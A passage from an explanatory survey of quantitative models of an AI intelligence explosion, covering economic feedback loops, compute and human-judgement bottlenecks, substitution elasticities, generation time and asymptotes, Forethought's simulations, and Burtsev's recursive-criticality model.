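Both calculations hold the supply of chips fixed, but better models also bring in money, which pays for more chips and data. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) presents a general model of such economic loops and of technological loops, in which research in different sectors feeds back into itself. In this model, growth becomes explosive if the two kinds of loop together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

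Cunningham and colleagues apply this to AI. New money raises capability directly when it pays for training compute and data, and indirectly when it pays for experiments and for AI agents that look for better algorithms. If spending on these inputs grows in proportion to revenue, the condition becomes

core loop + training and data loop + research compute loop > 1

The core loop is the product of the same three factors as before, and it was 0.83 in the invented example where progress faded. Suppose that a 1 per cent rise in capability increases revenue by 0.1 per cent, that 1 per cent more training compute raises capability by 1 per cent, and that extra data have no effect. The training loop then contributes 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. Suppose also that 1 per cent more compute for experiments and agents raises yearly algorithmic improvement by 0.5 per cent. The research compute loop then contributes 0.1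 × 0.5 / (1 − 0.4), or about 0.08. The total is 1.02, which is just enough for progress to accelerate, although neither the core loop nor the economic loops would be enough alone.

In principle, the training and data loop could sustain acceleration without better algorithms. Higher capability would raise revenue, which would pay for more training compute, which would raise capability again. Chips count as part of the system because revenue from the models pays for them. A laboratory that accelerated only because investors kept giving it more money for unrelated reasons would depend on an outside input.

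The economic loop can operate within one company or across a whole economy. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, but investors supply much of what they spend, so their budgets depend on what investors expect from future models. Across the economy, AI's effect has been small so far. In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine out of ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

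In a simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, fully automating software research and automating 5 per cent of the work in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years. The six years begin once software research is fully automated. Bottlenecks don't change the result if automation spreads to other tasks fast enough. Cunningham and colleagues leave the economic loops out of their calibration, partly because they expect the larger ones to be slower.

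## Compute, data and human work as bottlenecks

AI speeds up some parts of research much more than others. An agent can write the code for an experiment in minutes, but the experiment may still occupy the chips for a week, and a person may have to decide what the result means. Because of these delays, better models speed up research less, which leaves the feedback loop further from the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. How much further depends on how large the slow parts are and whether a laboratory can work around them.

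### The part that stays slow

Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI makes 80 days' worth of the work ten times faster. Those 80 days shrink to 8 and the other 20 stay as they were, so the project takes 28 days. That is about 3.6 times faster. In general, if a share f of the work runs s times as fast, the whole project runs faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. Even if AI did its 80 days of work instantly, the project would still take 20 days, so AI can't make it more than five times faster.

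Once AI is fast at its share of the work, further speed gains don't help much. If AI does 80 per cent of the work, raising its speed from ten to 100 times the original makes the project 4.8 times faster instead of 3.6. Extending AI to 95 per cent of the work, at only ten times the original speed, makes the project 6.9 times faster and raises the maximum possible speedup from five times to 20.

### Tadepalli's task model

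In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, the economist Karthik Tadepalli (2026) models AI research by separating the share of research tasks that AI can do at all from its inference efficiency, which is how much work it does on those tasks per unit of inference compute. Most earlier models measure all research effort in one unit, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli objects that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

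In his model, a fixed staff and a fixed stock of chips divide the tasks between them, and people can move to the tasks that AI can't do. If AI can do a share α of the tasks, then even unlimited AI labour can't raise research capacity above what the staff could do alone by more than a factor of

(1 / (1 − α))^(1 / (1 − σ))

Here σ, between 0 and 1, measures how easily extra work on some tasks makes up for too little work on others. With α at 80 per cent, the limit is again five if σ is zero, and about 62 if σ is 0.61, the value in Tadepalli's main calculation. Gains in inference efficiency bring research closer to this limit but can't raise it, so if nothing else improves, the tasks left to people eventually determine how fast research goes.

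Widening the range of tasks AI can do isn't enough either, because the same chips then have to cover more tasks, and research capacity can never exceed the combined labour of the staff and the AI. Acceleration sustains itself only if each doubling of cumulative research more than doubles both the supply of AI labour and the limit set by the tasks humans still do. In the long run, research grows only as fast as the slower of the two.

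Tadepalli estimates that inference efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold. The ratio of the two growth rates gives a return of 1.07, just above the threshold of one. To estimate the share of tasks AI can do, he uses METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. He assumes that AI can do every research task shorter than its horizon and none longer. Under this assumption, the lengths of 96 METR tasks imply that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work still left to people. If people were doing 20 per cent of all research work, one doubling would leave them with 8 per cent and the next with about 3.

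The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. After removing the growth due to more compute, Tadepalli gets a return of 3.45 for the limit set by human tasks. Both returns are uncertain, so he ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the inputs. Both returns were above one in 49 per cent of the simulations, and inference efficiency had the lower return in 80 per cent. He warns that the 49 per cent is not the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the input ranges he chose.

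The estimate for human tasks may be too high because it ranks tasks only by length. In the NeurIPS test, agents completed days of engineering but were bad at deciding whether a failed experiment deserved another try, a decision that can take a person a few minutes. If the work left to people requires difficult judgment rather than a lot of time, agents with growing time horizons will automate it more slowly than the model implies. The model also leaves out experimental compute, which Tadepalli himself calls one of the biggest potential bottlenecks.

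### Can researchers replace experiments?

Two inputs are substitutes if more of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and complements if each needs the other. Researchers and compute are substitutes if a laboratory with twice as many researchers and the same chips can plan its experiments well enough to learn as much from half as many. They are complements if the new researchers just have to wait their turn to use the chips.

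Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is above one for substitutes and below one for complements. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu show how much depends on it. They consider a laboratory with fixed hardware after AI has become able to replace its researchers completely. With φ = 0.4 and λ = 1 in Jones's equation, the possible outcomes are:

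| Elasticity of substitution | Strength of the loop | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Above one | φ + λ = 1.4 | Accelerates |
| Exactly one, with labour contributing a third | φ + λ/3 = 0.73 | Fades |
| Below one | φ = 0.4 | Fades |

When the elasticity is below one, extra AI labour eventually adds almost nothing. Progress could then keep accelerating only if φ were above one, in which case a fixed team of people could have produced an explosion without AI. Acceleration is also hard to sustain in the middle case, where the elasticity is one. Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, give compute a weight of about two thirds, which cuts the return to research to roughly a third and puts it below one.

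To estimate the elasticity, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations of pay, staff and computing at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the firms used far more of it per employee. They appear to have substituted computing for researchers, and the estimated elasticity is 2.58.

Whitfill and Wu then tried a version in which research needs experiments close in size to the largest models. They calculated the number of such experiments by dividing research compute by training compute. Because the largest models grew quickly, the price of one of these experiments rose faster than researchers' pay. The firms were therefore spending a growing share of their money on the input that was becoming more expensive, as they would if researchers couldn't replace experiments. The estimated elasticity of substitution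 is −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would make researchers and experiments perfect complements.

The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu assume that every firm's research compute was always a third of its training compute, whereas Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI in 2024 implies that experiments used nine times as much compute as final training runs. Getting the ratio wrong would affect the results only if the true ratio changed over time. Such a change would most distort the version with large experiments, which in effect assumes that the number of such experiments never changed. The estimate of 2.58 also depends on how the price of compute is calculated. Another method lowers it to 0.89, which makes the inputs complements.

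Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. They suggest that the best test would be for laboratories to assign teams random amounts of labour and compute. A much cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### Smaller and better-chosen experiments

Forethought, the research organisation that published Eth and Davidson's report, doubts that evidence from other industries applies to AI. One estimate for American manufacturing puts the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital at 0.7. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates that with an elasticity near this, and equal weights on labour and compute, unlimited AI labour could make software progress only about six times faster. Forethought finds this limit implausibly low because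 abundant AI researchers could stop unpromising experiments early, optimise every piece of code and think much harder about what to test. The economic estimates also cover only increases in the number of researchers, and smarter researchers may help more than additional ones.

If an algorithm becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. But the number of experiments at the size of the largest models stays the same, because those models grow too. Forethought replies that algorithmic progress did not slow over the past decade, even though the world could run fewer and fewer of these large experiments.

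If a laboratory can predict how a method will work in a large model from a test a thousandth of the size, it can run 1,000 useful experiments in place of one. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a fixed advantage of this kind, however large, doesn't change whether progress accelerates. To change that, AI researchers would have to keep finding ways to learn from smaller and smaller tests.

Forethought's best guess is that the elasticity lies between about 0.83 and one, and that compute won't prevent an explosion in its early stages. At the lower end, progress can become at most 32 times faster. Under Forethought's own formula, 1,000 times as much AI labour makes progress about 32 times faster at an elasticity of one, but only about ten times faster at 0.83. This seems to conflict with Forethought's claim that the choice within this range makes little difference until AI labour has grown enormously.

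### Algorithms that work better at scale

Small experiments are a more reliable guide to large models when an improvement helps both about equally. An earlier estimate put the total gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the sources of this gain by training small language models with and without the period's main inventions. Most of the inventions individually cut compute by less than half. Together, the inventions made a small model only 7.9 times as efficient, compared with the 21.7 times expected from multiplying their separate gains.

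The missing gains seem to come from inventions that help large models more than small ones. The most important is the Transformer, which replaced an older type of network, the LSTM. When Gundlach and colleagues trained both types, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extrapolating to the compute that a typical notable model used in 2023, they estimate a 352-fold gap between LSTMs and early Transformers. A better balance between model size and training data adds another factor of 3.7.

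Together they account for a 3,360-fold gain. If every doubling counts equally, these two changes supply 88 per cent of it. A laboratory that had kept its training compute at the 2012 level would have missed most of the progress.

This is a serious problem for an explosion driven only by software, in which training compute hardly grows. In a later article on data, Forethought accepts that it could "very plausibly block" such an explosion. If algorithms would have improved only half as fast with constant training compute, the return to research is half the estimate from historical data, and the median estimate for computer vision falls from 1.4 to 0.7. The problem also weakens Forethought's argument from the past decade, since growing training runs may be why algorithms kept improving.

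Cunningham and colleagues suggest another explanation. Researchers expected more compute every year, so they had good reason to look for methods that work well at large scale. If compute stopped growing, they might look for other methods and find them. It is hard to distinguish the two explanations using historical data, because compute grew throughout the period.

The evidence also has limits. The largest model that Gundlach and colleagues trained had only 29 million parameters, so the 352-fold gap is extrapolated far beyond their experiments. They did not test better training data, and their analysis stops in 2023, before most of the recent gains from reinforcement learning. They warn that small experiments can make the most valuable inventions look unimpressive. But if their extrapolation is right, a careful series of small experiments can reveal which inventions will matter at scale.

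### Retraining from scratch

A better training method helps only once a lab has trained a successor with it. If each training run takes three months, there can be at most four generations of models a year, even if agents invent new methods every day.

A fixed delay between generations rules out infinite capability in finite time, but progress can still keep accelerating if the laboratory makes each jump in capability bigger than the one before. The laboratory can also use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the training runs. If new methods make training four times as efficient, the next run can take half as long and still give the model the equivalent of twice as much compute. Capability then rises less than it would with a full-length run.

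Developers can improve some capabilities without training a new model, by changing the scaffold or training an existing model further. Tom Davidson and colleagues argued in 2023 that such methods can raise capabilities significantly. However, the Darwin Gödel Machine showed that improving the scaffold helps less once the tools no longer limit the model's performance.

### Scarce data

A shortage of human text matters less for recursive self-improvement than it might seem. Forethought notes that better algorithms reach the same capability with less data as well as less compute, and that a laboratory can use the same data in many experiments. Data quality is harder to maintain. Developers now pay experts for demonstrations and build practice tasks from software that people wrote. Once AI is better than those experts, it has to create better training material than any that exists.

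New methods also have no documentation at first. Today's models learned about the Transformer from millions of tutorials, discussions and programs. If AI invents a replacement, its successors will have only what AI writes about it. That may be too little, because today's models need many examples to learn something well. An AI that matches human researchers on existing methods could therefore do worse than them on methods it invented itself.

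Forethought expects both problems to slow progress but not to stop it from accelerating. Suppose successive steps would otherwise take 12, 10 and 8 months. If scarce data make each step 50 per cent longer, they take 18, 15 and 12 months, and progress still speeds up.

This works only if the penalty stays about the same. If it grew from 50 to 80 to 125 per cent, every step would take 18 months and there would be no acceleration. The penalty could plausibly grow, since in R-Zero the questions a model wrote for itself got worse from round to round. Forethought responds that AI could spend more time constructing and checking its material. Checking an answer is often easier than finding one, though this is more true of code and mathematics than of research plans.

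A shortage of data may matter more before recursive self-improvement begins than after. There is plenty of code to learn from but much less material that demonstrates good research judgement. Forethought thinks this could delay the automation of AI research, though it doubts that a shortage of data would stop an intelligence explosion afterwards.

### Hardware and real-world tests

Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, calls the idea that AI systems will start producing better and better successors by themselves "nonsense". In Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, he says a system would also have to improve its own training and hardware and test itself exhaustively in the real world.

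Laboratories already use AI to improve training. Hardware is a stronger objection to rapid self-improvement, because factories and power stations take years to build even if AI designs the chips quickly. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026. However, an intelligence explosion driven by software could start on existing chips if they have enough unused potential, and nobody knows how much they have.

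The importance of real-world testing depends on what the system is for. A laboratory that wants AI to get better at AI research can test it on in-house projects, but a system for medicine or manufacturing needs evidence from hospitals or factories, which takes longer to collect.

Forethought replies that a method of learning can transfer to new areas even when a trained network can't. A network trained on chess is bad at Go, but AlphaZero's learning method worked for both games. AI inside a data centre might therefore discover a method that learns from as few examples as a person does, then use it to learn other jobs from a few months of real data. That would answer much of Bentley's objection, but only if AI finds such a method before the lack of outside testing becomes a problem.

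### Research judgement

People still decide which research questions justify the computing power, and the evidence on whether AI has good research ideas is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite one study in which AI-generated ideas were rated highly compared with human ones, and another that found agents weak at both choosing research and carrying it out. A high rating for an idea is also weak evidence that an agent would recognise, halfway through, that the idea isn't working.

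Human judgement becomes more of a bottleneck as the rest of research gets faster. If it accounts for 5 per cent of research work and nothing can substitute for it, research can run at most 20 times faster until AI takes over some of the judging. People may also need more time to decide which results to trust if agents produce ten times as many. Anthropic's engineers already struggle to review all the code that Claude writes.

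The rise in Claude's win rate against researchers' next steps is some evidence that judgement can improve too. The gain could be large, because a researcher who picks better experiments needs fewer of them. Forethought cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that AI progress would be six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. The survey is very small and the case hypothetical, but the result suggests that better judgement could partly make up for scarce compute.

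### Which limits could stop the loop

Retraining makes each step take longer, as do data problems that hardly change. Both mostly lower the constant k in Jones's equation rather than the exponents, so a loop strong enough to accelerate would still accelerate, but from a slower start.

Fixed compute can stop the self-improvement loop, either because extra researchers are useless without compute for more experiments or because the best new algorithms need larger training runs. The need for human work can also stop it if the share of tasks that AI can't do stops shrinking. In these cases, each improvement in AI adds less to research than the one before, until the gains are too small to keep the loop going.

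A shortage of compute might not last, since AI companies can use their revenue to buy more chips. The pace of progress would then depend largely on factories, power supplies and investors. The loop could also speed up research a great deal before it reached any of these limits. If human judgement capped research at 20 times today's speed, a laboratory near that cap could at first do about a year's research at today's pace in less than three weeks.

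## How to read models of an intelligence explosion

A model of an intelligence explosion turns assumptions about research, computing and delays into a curve, sometimes with a date. Most of these models build on Jones's equation, in which progress accelerates if the current level is raised to a total power above one. Accelerating curves can still differ enormously, and some of their most dramatic features come from the form of the equation rather than from evidence about AI.

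### Four shapes of growth

The four quantities in this table all start at 2. The second column gives the rule for each, with A as the current level.

| Shape | Yearly improvement is proportional to | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fading | Nothing (it stays constant) | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| Exponential | A | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
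| Faster than exponential, no asymptote | A × log A | 2 | 4 | 16 | 256 | 65,536 | 4.3 billion |
| Singular | A² | 2 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 5 | 10 | Infinite |

Fading growth never stops in this example, but the yearly rise falls from 100 per cent to 20 per cent. The exponential quantity doubles every year, and the one below it squares itself every year. The singular curve follows the formula 10 / (5 − t), where t is the time in years. It has a vertical asymptote at the end of year five, so it passes every finite level before then. After four years it has only caught up with the fading curve, but it reaches 100 about five weeks before the end of year five and 1,000 less than four days before.

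Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that growth can keep accelerating without reaching an asymptote. Jones's equation can't produce this third shape because any total power above one gives an asymptote, so people who use the equation tend to treat all accelerating growth as singular. In the earlier example with a total of 1.1, the doublings shrink by the same percentage each time, so together they take only about 15 years. In the third row of the table, the doublings take 12, 7, 5 and 3.9 months. They also shrink towards zero, but so slowly that their total length grows without limit and the curve never becomes infinite.

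Ord suggests that an AI system might follow the A × log A rule if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's productivity is proportional to log A because they learn a little from one another's work. He admits this is a narrow case. If improvements become slightly harder to find, growth may slow to an ordinary exponential or less, and if the logarithm is raised to a power even slightly above one, the asymptote returns. The case for growth without an asymptote is much stronger once a model includes the time it takes to build a new system.

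### Generation time

An equation like Jones's treats improvement as continuous, as if every small gain instantly helped produce the next. Real feedback loops run in steps, and generation time is the time one step takes, from one system to the successor it helped make.

If every generation takes a year, only ten can finish in ten years. Each adds a finite amount, so capability is still finite at that point, and the same is true of any other date. An asymptote requires infinitely many generations before a fixed date, so the generations must get shorter and shorter. The table compares a system in which each generation takes half as long as the one before with a system in which every generation takes 12 months. Both start with a capability of 2.

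| Generation | Halving: length | Halving: finished after | Capability, adding 1 each time | Fixed: finished after | Capability, squaring each time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 3 | 12 months | 4 |
| 2 | 6 months | 18 months | 4 | 24 months | 16 |
| 3 | 3 months | 21 months | 5 | 36 months | 256 |
| 4 | 1.5 months | 22.5 months | 6 | 48 months | 65,536 |
| 10 | 17 hours | 23.98 months | 12 | 120 months | A number with 309 digits |

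Each of the first system's steps takes half as long as the one before, and together they add up to 24 months. Its capability therefore becomes infinite at 24 months, even though it gains only 1 per step. The second system's gains are much larger, but its capability always stays finite.

The argument doesn't require each generation to take half as long as the one before. If each took 10 per cent less time, starting from 12 months, the total would still be finite, at 120 months. But if the nth generation took 12/n months (12, 6, 4, 3, 2.4 and so on), the total would have no limit. Ord's theorem requires both that the generation times add up to a finite total and that capability grows without bound as the generations go on. Doing better on one condition can't make up for failing the other.

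Chalmers's argument about computing speed, which he took from Yudkowsky, meets both conditions because faster chips make the designers think faster, which shortens the next generation. Ord finds an earlier version in a 1985 paper by Ray Solomonoff. Ord doubts that any real loop could keep getting shorter this way. A new method for manufacturing chips can take decades, and a better pretraining run takes months. An agent can rewrite its scaffold in seconds, but the scaffold is a small part of the system, and improvements to it soon run out.

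If generation time can't fall below some minimum, growth becomes exponential once generations reach that minimum, provided each one still multiplies capability by the same factor. If each generation took one month and doubled capability, for example, capability would grow 4,096-fold a year. Ord expects something like exponential progress at human speed, then a period of acceleration as AI shortens the loop, then faster exponential progress at machine speed, and finally a plateau. He stresses that growth without an asymptote isn't necessarily safe, since research at a steady ten times its present speed would fit a decade of progress into each year.

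Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, reach the same result in a different way. In their models, AI improves through separate ideas that arrive at random, and faster as the AI gets better. They prove that any fixed delay, however short, before an improvement feeds back into research prevents an infinity, though growth can still be faster than exponential.

The mathematics therefore seems sound, but its practical importance is less clear. Hardly anyone who uses these models expects a real infinity, and a laboratory might go through many short generations before they reach the minimum length. Ord's argument matters more in the later stages, when that minimum determines the speed of progress. It also affects what people can infer from early data. If capability grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after, then under Jones's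 equation that would suggest an approaching asymptote. But if the monthly rate kept rising by ten percentage points each month, capability would be about 310 times higher after a year and would never become infinite.

### What an infinity in an equation means

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to two thousand years of world population figures. According to Li and colleagues, the curve became infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. The equation assumed that a larger population always grows faster in percentage terms, which had been roughly true for a long time but stopped being true in the 1960s. The curve fitted the past well, but the date showed only that this assumption would have to fail before then.

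An asymptote in a model of AI means the same thing. Before the date of the asymptote, something the model leaves out must become important, such as a shortage of chips, a minimum generation time or a limit to what software can do. The model may still be useful until then. Ord notes that a singular curve might fit for only a short time but still cover a very large range of capability, because it rises so steeply near the end.

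The predicted date of infinite capability can depend on small choices, such as how "doubling time" is defined. Li and colleagues work through an equation in which capability has a total power of 1.39 and a doubling time of 4.5 months, and the same equation and doubling time can give three different dates. If the first doubling actually takes 4.5 months, capability becomes infinite after 19.0 months. If 4.5 months is how long doubling would take at a constant percentage growth rate equal to the initial one, capability becomes infinite after 16.7 months. If it is how long doubling would take if capability kept rising by the same amount each month as at the start, capability becomes infinite after 11.5 months.

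In the model with random ideas, the relative uncertainty about the remaining time doesn't shrink as the infinity gets closer, even for an observer who knows every parameter. Early on, it is also hard to tell that ideas are arriving faster. Li and colleagues give a formula for how many improvements an observer must see to distinguish acceleration from steady exponential growth. If each improvement raises capability by 5 per cent and the observer accepts a 5 per cent chance of mistaking either one for the other, the number is about 45. By then capability has risen ninefold, and more than half of the expected time to the infinity has passed. The formula assumes the observer knows the starting rate and sees every improvement when it happens, which nobody outside a laboratory can do.

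### The unit of capability

Whether growth looks exponential depends on the scale. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that doubling compute adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so it counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips. If the index rose by a steady 9 points a year, effective compute would grow like this:

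| Year | Index score | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 |
| 1 | 109 | 4 |
| 2 | 118 | 16 |
| 3 | 127 | 64 |

A chart of the index shows a straight line and a chart of effective compute shows an exponential, and both are correct. Ord gives the example of chess ratings. The Elo rating is the logarithm of a player's strength, which determines the odds of winning. When chess programs gain the same number of rating points each year, their odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially.

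A forecaster who says that AI progress is "only linear" may therefore agree completely with one who calls it exponential. But switching between effective compute and its logarithm can't create or remove an asymptote, because if effective compute became infinite at some date, its logarithm would too.

One measure of a system's progress can go to infinity while another stays finite. Suppose a system makes one mistake in every 100 tasks, then one in 1,000, then one in 10,000, and finally none. The average number of tasks between failures rises from 100 to 1,000 to 10,000 to infinity, while the share of tasks it gets right rises only from 99 to 100 per cent. The infinity just means that the system has stopped making mistakes. Ord thinks METR's time horizon works somewhat like the time between failures. An infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in METR's tests, but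 a system could achieve that and still be poor at learning from a few examples or thinking of new ideas.

The same problem arises with efficiency. Many models, including the one by Eth and Davidson, count how many AI researchers a fixed stock of chips can run. Ord calls this a "labour explosion" because these models describe a growing number of researchers, and a model of rising intelligence is still missing. He considers a labour explosion a lower limit on what might happen, because AI could also work on making itself more intelligent. But even unlimited computing power might not help current methods with tasks where there is no clear way to score an answer.

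*Summary*, an online digest of Thorstad's paper, describes a related dispute about how fast the intelligence of AI systems has grown. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used trends in hardware and software to suggest that it had been doubling every 18 months. Thorstad replies that intelligence has grown much more slowly than hardware. They can accept the same hardware data and still disagree because there is no agreed unit of intelligence.

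### Turning guesses into probabilities

Some models calculate many possible curves instead of one. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, estimates how much progress AI could make after it takes over all AI research, assuming computing power doesn't grow and research doesn't pause for people to catch up. At the start, 30 AI systems replace each human researcher, and each system is as capable as that person but thinks 30 times as fast.

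The simulation moves forward one software doubling at a time, using the rule

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

Here r is the return to software research, and p measures how much faster research goes when more researchers work in parallel. Before full automation, a doubling takes three months. At the median values in the table below, the first doubling after full automation takes about 11 days, and the next takes 3.4 per cent less time.

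Forethought sets a ceiling on software efficiency to keep its model from producing an infinity. The return falls steadily as software improves and reaches zero at the ceiling. If the return starts at 1.2, it drops below one a sixth of the way to the ceiling, counted in tenfold gains. Progress then slows, although most of the possible improvement is still to come.

Nobody knows the right values, so the simulation draws them at random from chosen ranges, runs the model, and repeats this many times.

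| Parameter | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate speedup of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Return to software research (r) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Response to parallel labour (p) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Distance to the ceiling, in years of recent progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |

A "year of progress" means a year at the recent overall pace, or about a tenfold rise in effective compute. On the scale that Cunningham and colleagues use, that is about 15 index points, nearly the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. The results give the share of simulations in which a given amount of progress happens within a given time. Forethought also ran two variants. In one, part of each software gain goes towards shortening training runs. In the other, AI speeds up research gradually over five years before it takes over the research completely.

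| Progress compressed | Main model | With retraining | With gradual automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years or more into 1 year | 57% | 57% | 59% |
| 3 years or more into 4 months | 41% | 41% | 48% |
| 10 years or more into 1 year | 18% | 19% | 32% |
| 10 years or more into 4 months | 12% | 14% | 24% |

Retraining hardly changes the results, which suggests that generation time matters little over this range. But the retraining variant assumes that training can always become shorter as research speeds up, an assumption Ord doubts. The figures for gradual automation are higher partly because Forethought also gave that variant a higher return and a more distant ceiling.

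### Which assumptions drive the results

The one-year results depend mostly on the immediate speedup. Forethought assumes that software and compute each supplied half of recent progress, so with compute fixed, software must improve at six times its recent pace to produce three years of overall progress in one year. The immediate speedup is at least six in 60 per cent of draws from the chosen range, and at least 20, enough for ten years of progress, in 17 per cent. If the pace stayed constant after the immediate speedup, the model would give 60 and 17 per cent, nearly the same as the full simulation's 57 and 18.

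Feedback still raises the total in some simulations, while the falling return lowers it in others. Over a year these effects roughly cancel out, but over four months feedback matters much more. With the immediate speedup alone, the chance of three years of progress in four months would be 21 per cent, compared with 41 per cent in the simulation. The chance of ten years of progress in that time would be zero, compared with 12 per cent.

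The range for the speedup comes largely from judgement. In a survey of five AI researchers, the average estimate was a fivefold speedup of overall progress, which Forethought converts to tenfold for software. When the researchers estimated each source of the speedup separately, their answers implied a 28-fold speedup. A simple formula gives about 15-fold, by multiplying 2.8 for having 30 times as many researchers by 5.5 for their thinking 30 times as fast. Forethought chose a median of eightfold to be cautious. The formula assumes that the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute is 1, but the value of this elasticity is one of the most disputed numbers in the subject.

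The median return of 1.2 comes from a chain of adjustments to the estimate of 1.4 for computer vision:

- Better training also produces more capable models, which doubles the return to 2.8.
- Improvements made after pretraining raise it to about 4.
- Fixed compute for experiments lowers it to about 3.
- Fixed hardware leaves no new scales at which to find easy improvements, which lowers it to 1.7.
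- Researchers will use up some of the easy improvements before full automation, which lowers it to 1.2.

Without the first adjustment, a doubling, the final return would be about 0.6, and progress would slow from the start. Forethought bases the doubling on small machine learning experiments, which suggest a factor of 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggest 2.5. The reported 60 per cent chance that progress accelerates at first is the share of the range from 0.4 to 3.6 that lies above one, measured on a logarithmic scale, so the simulation adds no evidence for it.

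The ceiling is the least certain input. Forethought estimates that a person's lifetime of learning takes about 10²⁴ calculations and assumes that the first fully automated researcher will need about 10²⁸ to train. Matching the efficiency of human learning would therefore allow a 10,000-fold gain. Forethought adds another four to ten tenfold gains based on guesses about how much better than a brain a learning system could be, for example with better teaching material or more data than anyone could take in during a lifetime.

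Forethought concludes that progress over a year could easily be three times as fast as it has been recently and might be ten times as fast, but won't be 30 times as fast without a fundamentally new approach. The ceiling rules out a 30-fold speedup because it leaves at most 16 years of progress at the recent pace in the main model and 19 in the variant with gradual automation. Forethought calls the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and puts little faith in the exact numbers.

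### Recursive criticality

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, borrows an idea from the study of epidemics. A disease spreads if each infected person infects more than one other. In the model, an improvement in AI amplifies itself if it leads to a larger improvement in the next round. The reproduction number is

R = (gain × share that gets through) / increase in difficulty

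Suppose a small improvement could make research 10 per cent more productive, but only 60 per cent of that benefit reaches the next model after testing and training. If the same improvement makes further progress 5 per cent harder, R is 6/5, or 1.2. Burtsev acknowledges that the threshold of R = 1 is closely related to the condition Cunningham and colleagues derived. His model adds several useful results about what happens near that threshold.

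More staff or chips can speed up progress without changing R, so fast progress doesn't prove that improvements amplify themselves. If R is only slightly above one, the amplification may at first be too slow to notice. The length of the loop also limits growth, because an extra gain can grow by at most a factor of R each time round, however much research a laboratory does. With an R of 1.2 and a six-month loop, it can grow by at most 20 per cent every six months.

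The most original result is that improvements can grow across several laboratories even if they would die out in each one alone. Suppose two laboratories each have an R of 0.7 on their own. If each also gains 0.4 for every 1 the other gains, through published research or shared tools, a gain of 1 in both becomes 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1 in the next round. Someone who calculates R from one company's data could therefore miss a feedback loop that runs through the whole industry.

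The scenarios deserve less weight. With no feedback, the model reaches human-level AI in 24 years and superhuman AI 72 years later. The strongest feedback shortens these periods to 4.5 years and less than half a year. But Burtsev chose the strength of the feedback to produce different kinds of outcome, and he took the 24 years from a survey of experts. He also placed human-level AI at 50 per cent of the way to a fixed ceiling and superhuman AI at 80 per cent. Moving superhuman AI to 70 per cent would cut the 72 years to 32. As Burtsev says himself, the scenarios illustrate how the equation behaves. They provide no evidence about when either kind of AI will arrive.

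### Questions to ask of any model

- **What does the vertical axis measure?** A rise in the number of AI researchers, in reliability or in an index score may have quite different consequences.
- **What stays fixed?** A model with constant chips and a model in which revenue buys more chips answer different questions, even if both call the result an intelligence explosion.
- **How long is one generation, and how short could it become?** If the model has no generation time, its steepest section is the least trustworthy.
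- **What remains if the feedback is switched off?** An impressive result may come almost entirely from a speedup that the modeller put in at the start.
- **Who chose the ceiling, and how?** The ceiling can decide how far progress goes before the simulation has even begun.
- **Which single input would reverse the conclusion?** If a plausible change to one number turns acceleration into slowdown, better evidence about that number is worth more than another thousand simulations.
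- **What could show within a year or two that the model is wrong?** If slow and explosive growth would look the same until shortly before the end, a good fit to past data is weak support for either.

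## How fast AI is speeding up AI research, and forecasts

Outsiders learn little about a feedback loop from a laboratory's public releases because the company may use its best models for months before selling them. METR based its estimate that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier on internal records, but Anthropic kept most of the key evidence out of the published version.

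### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

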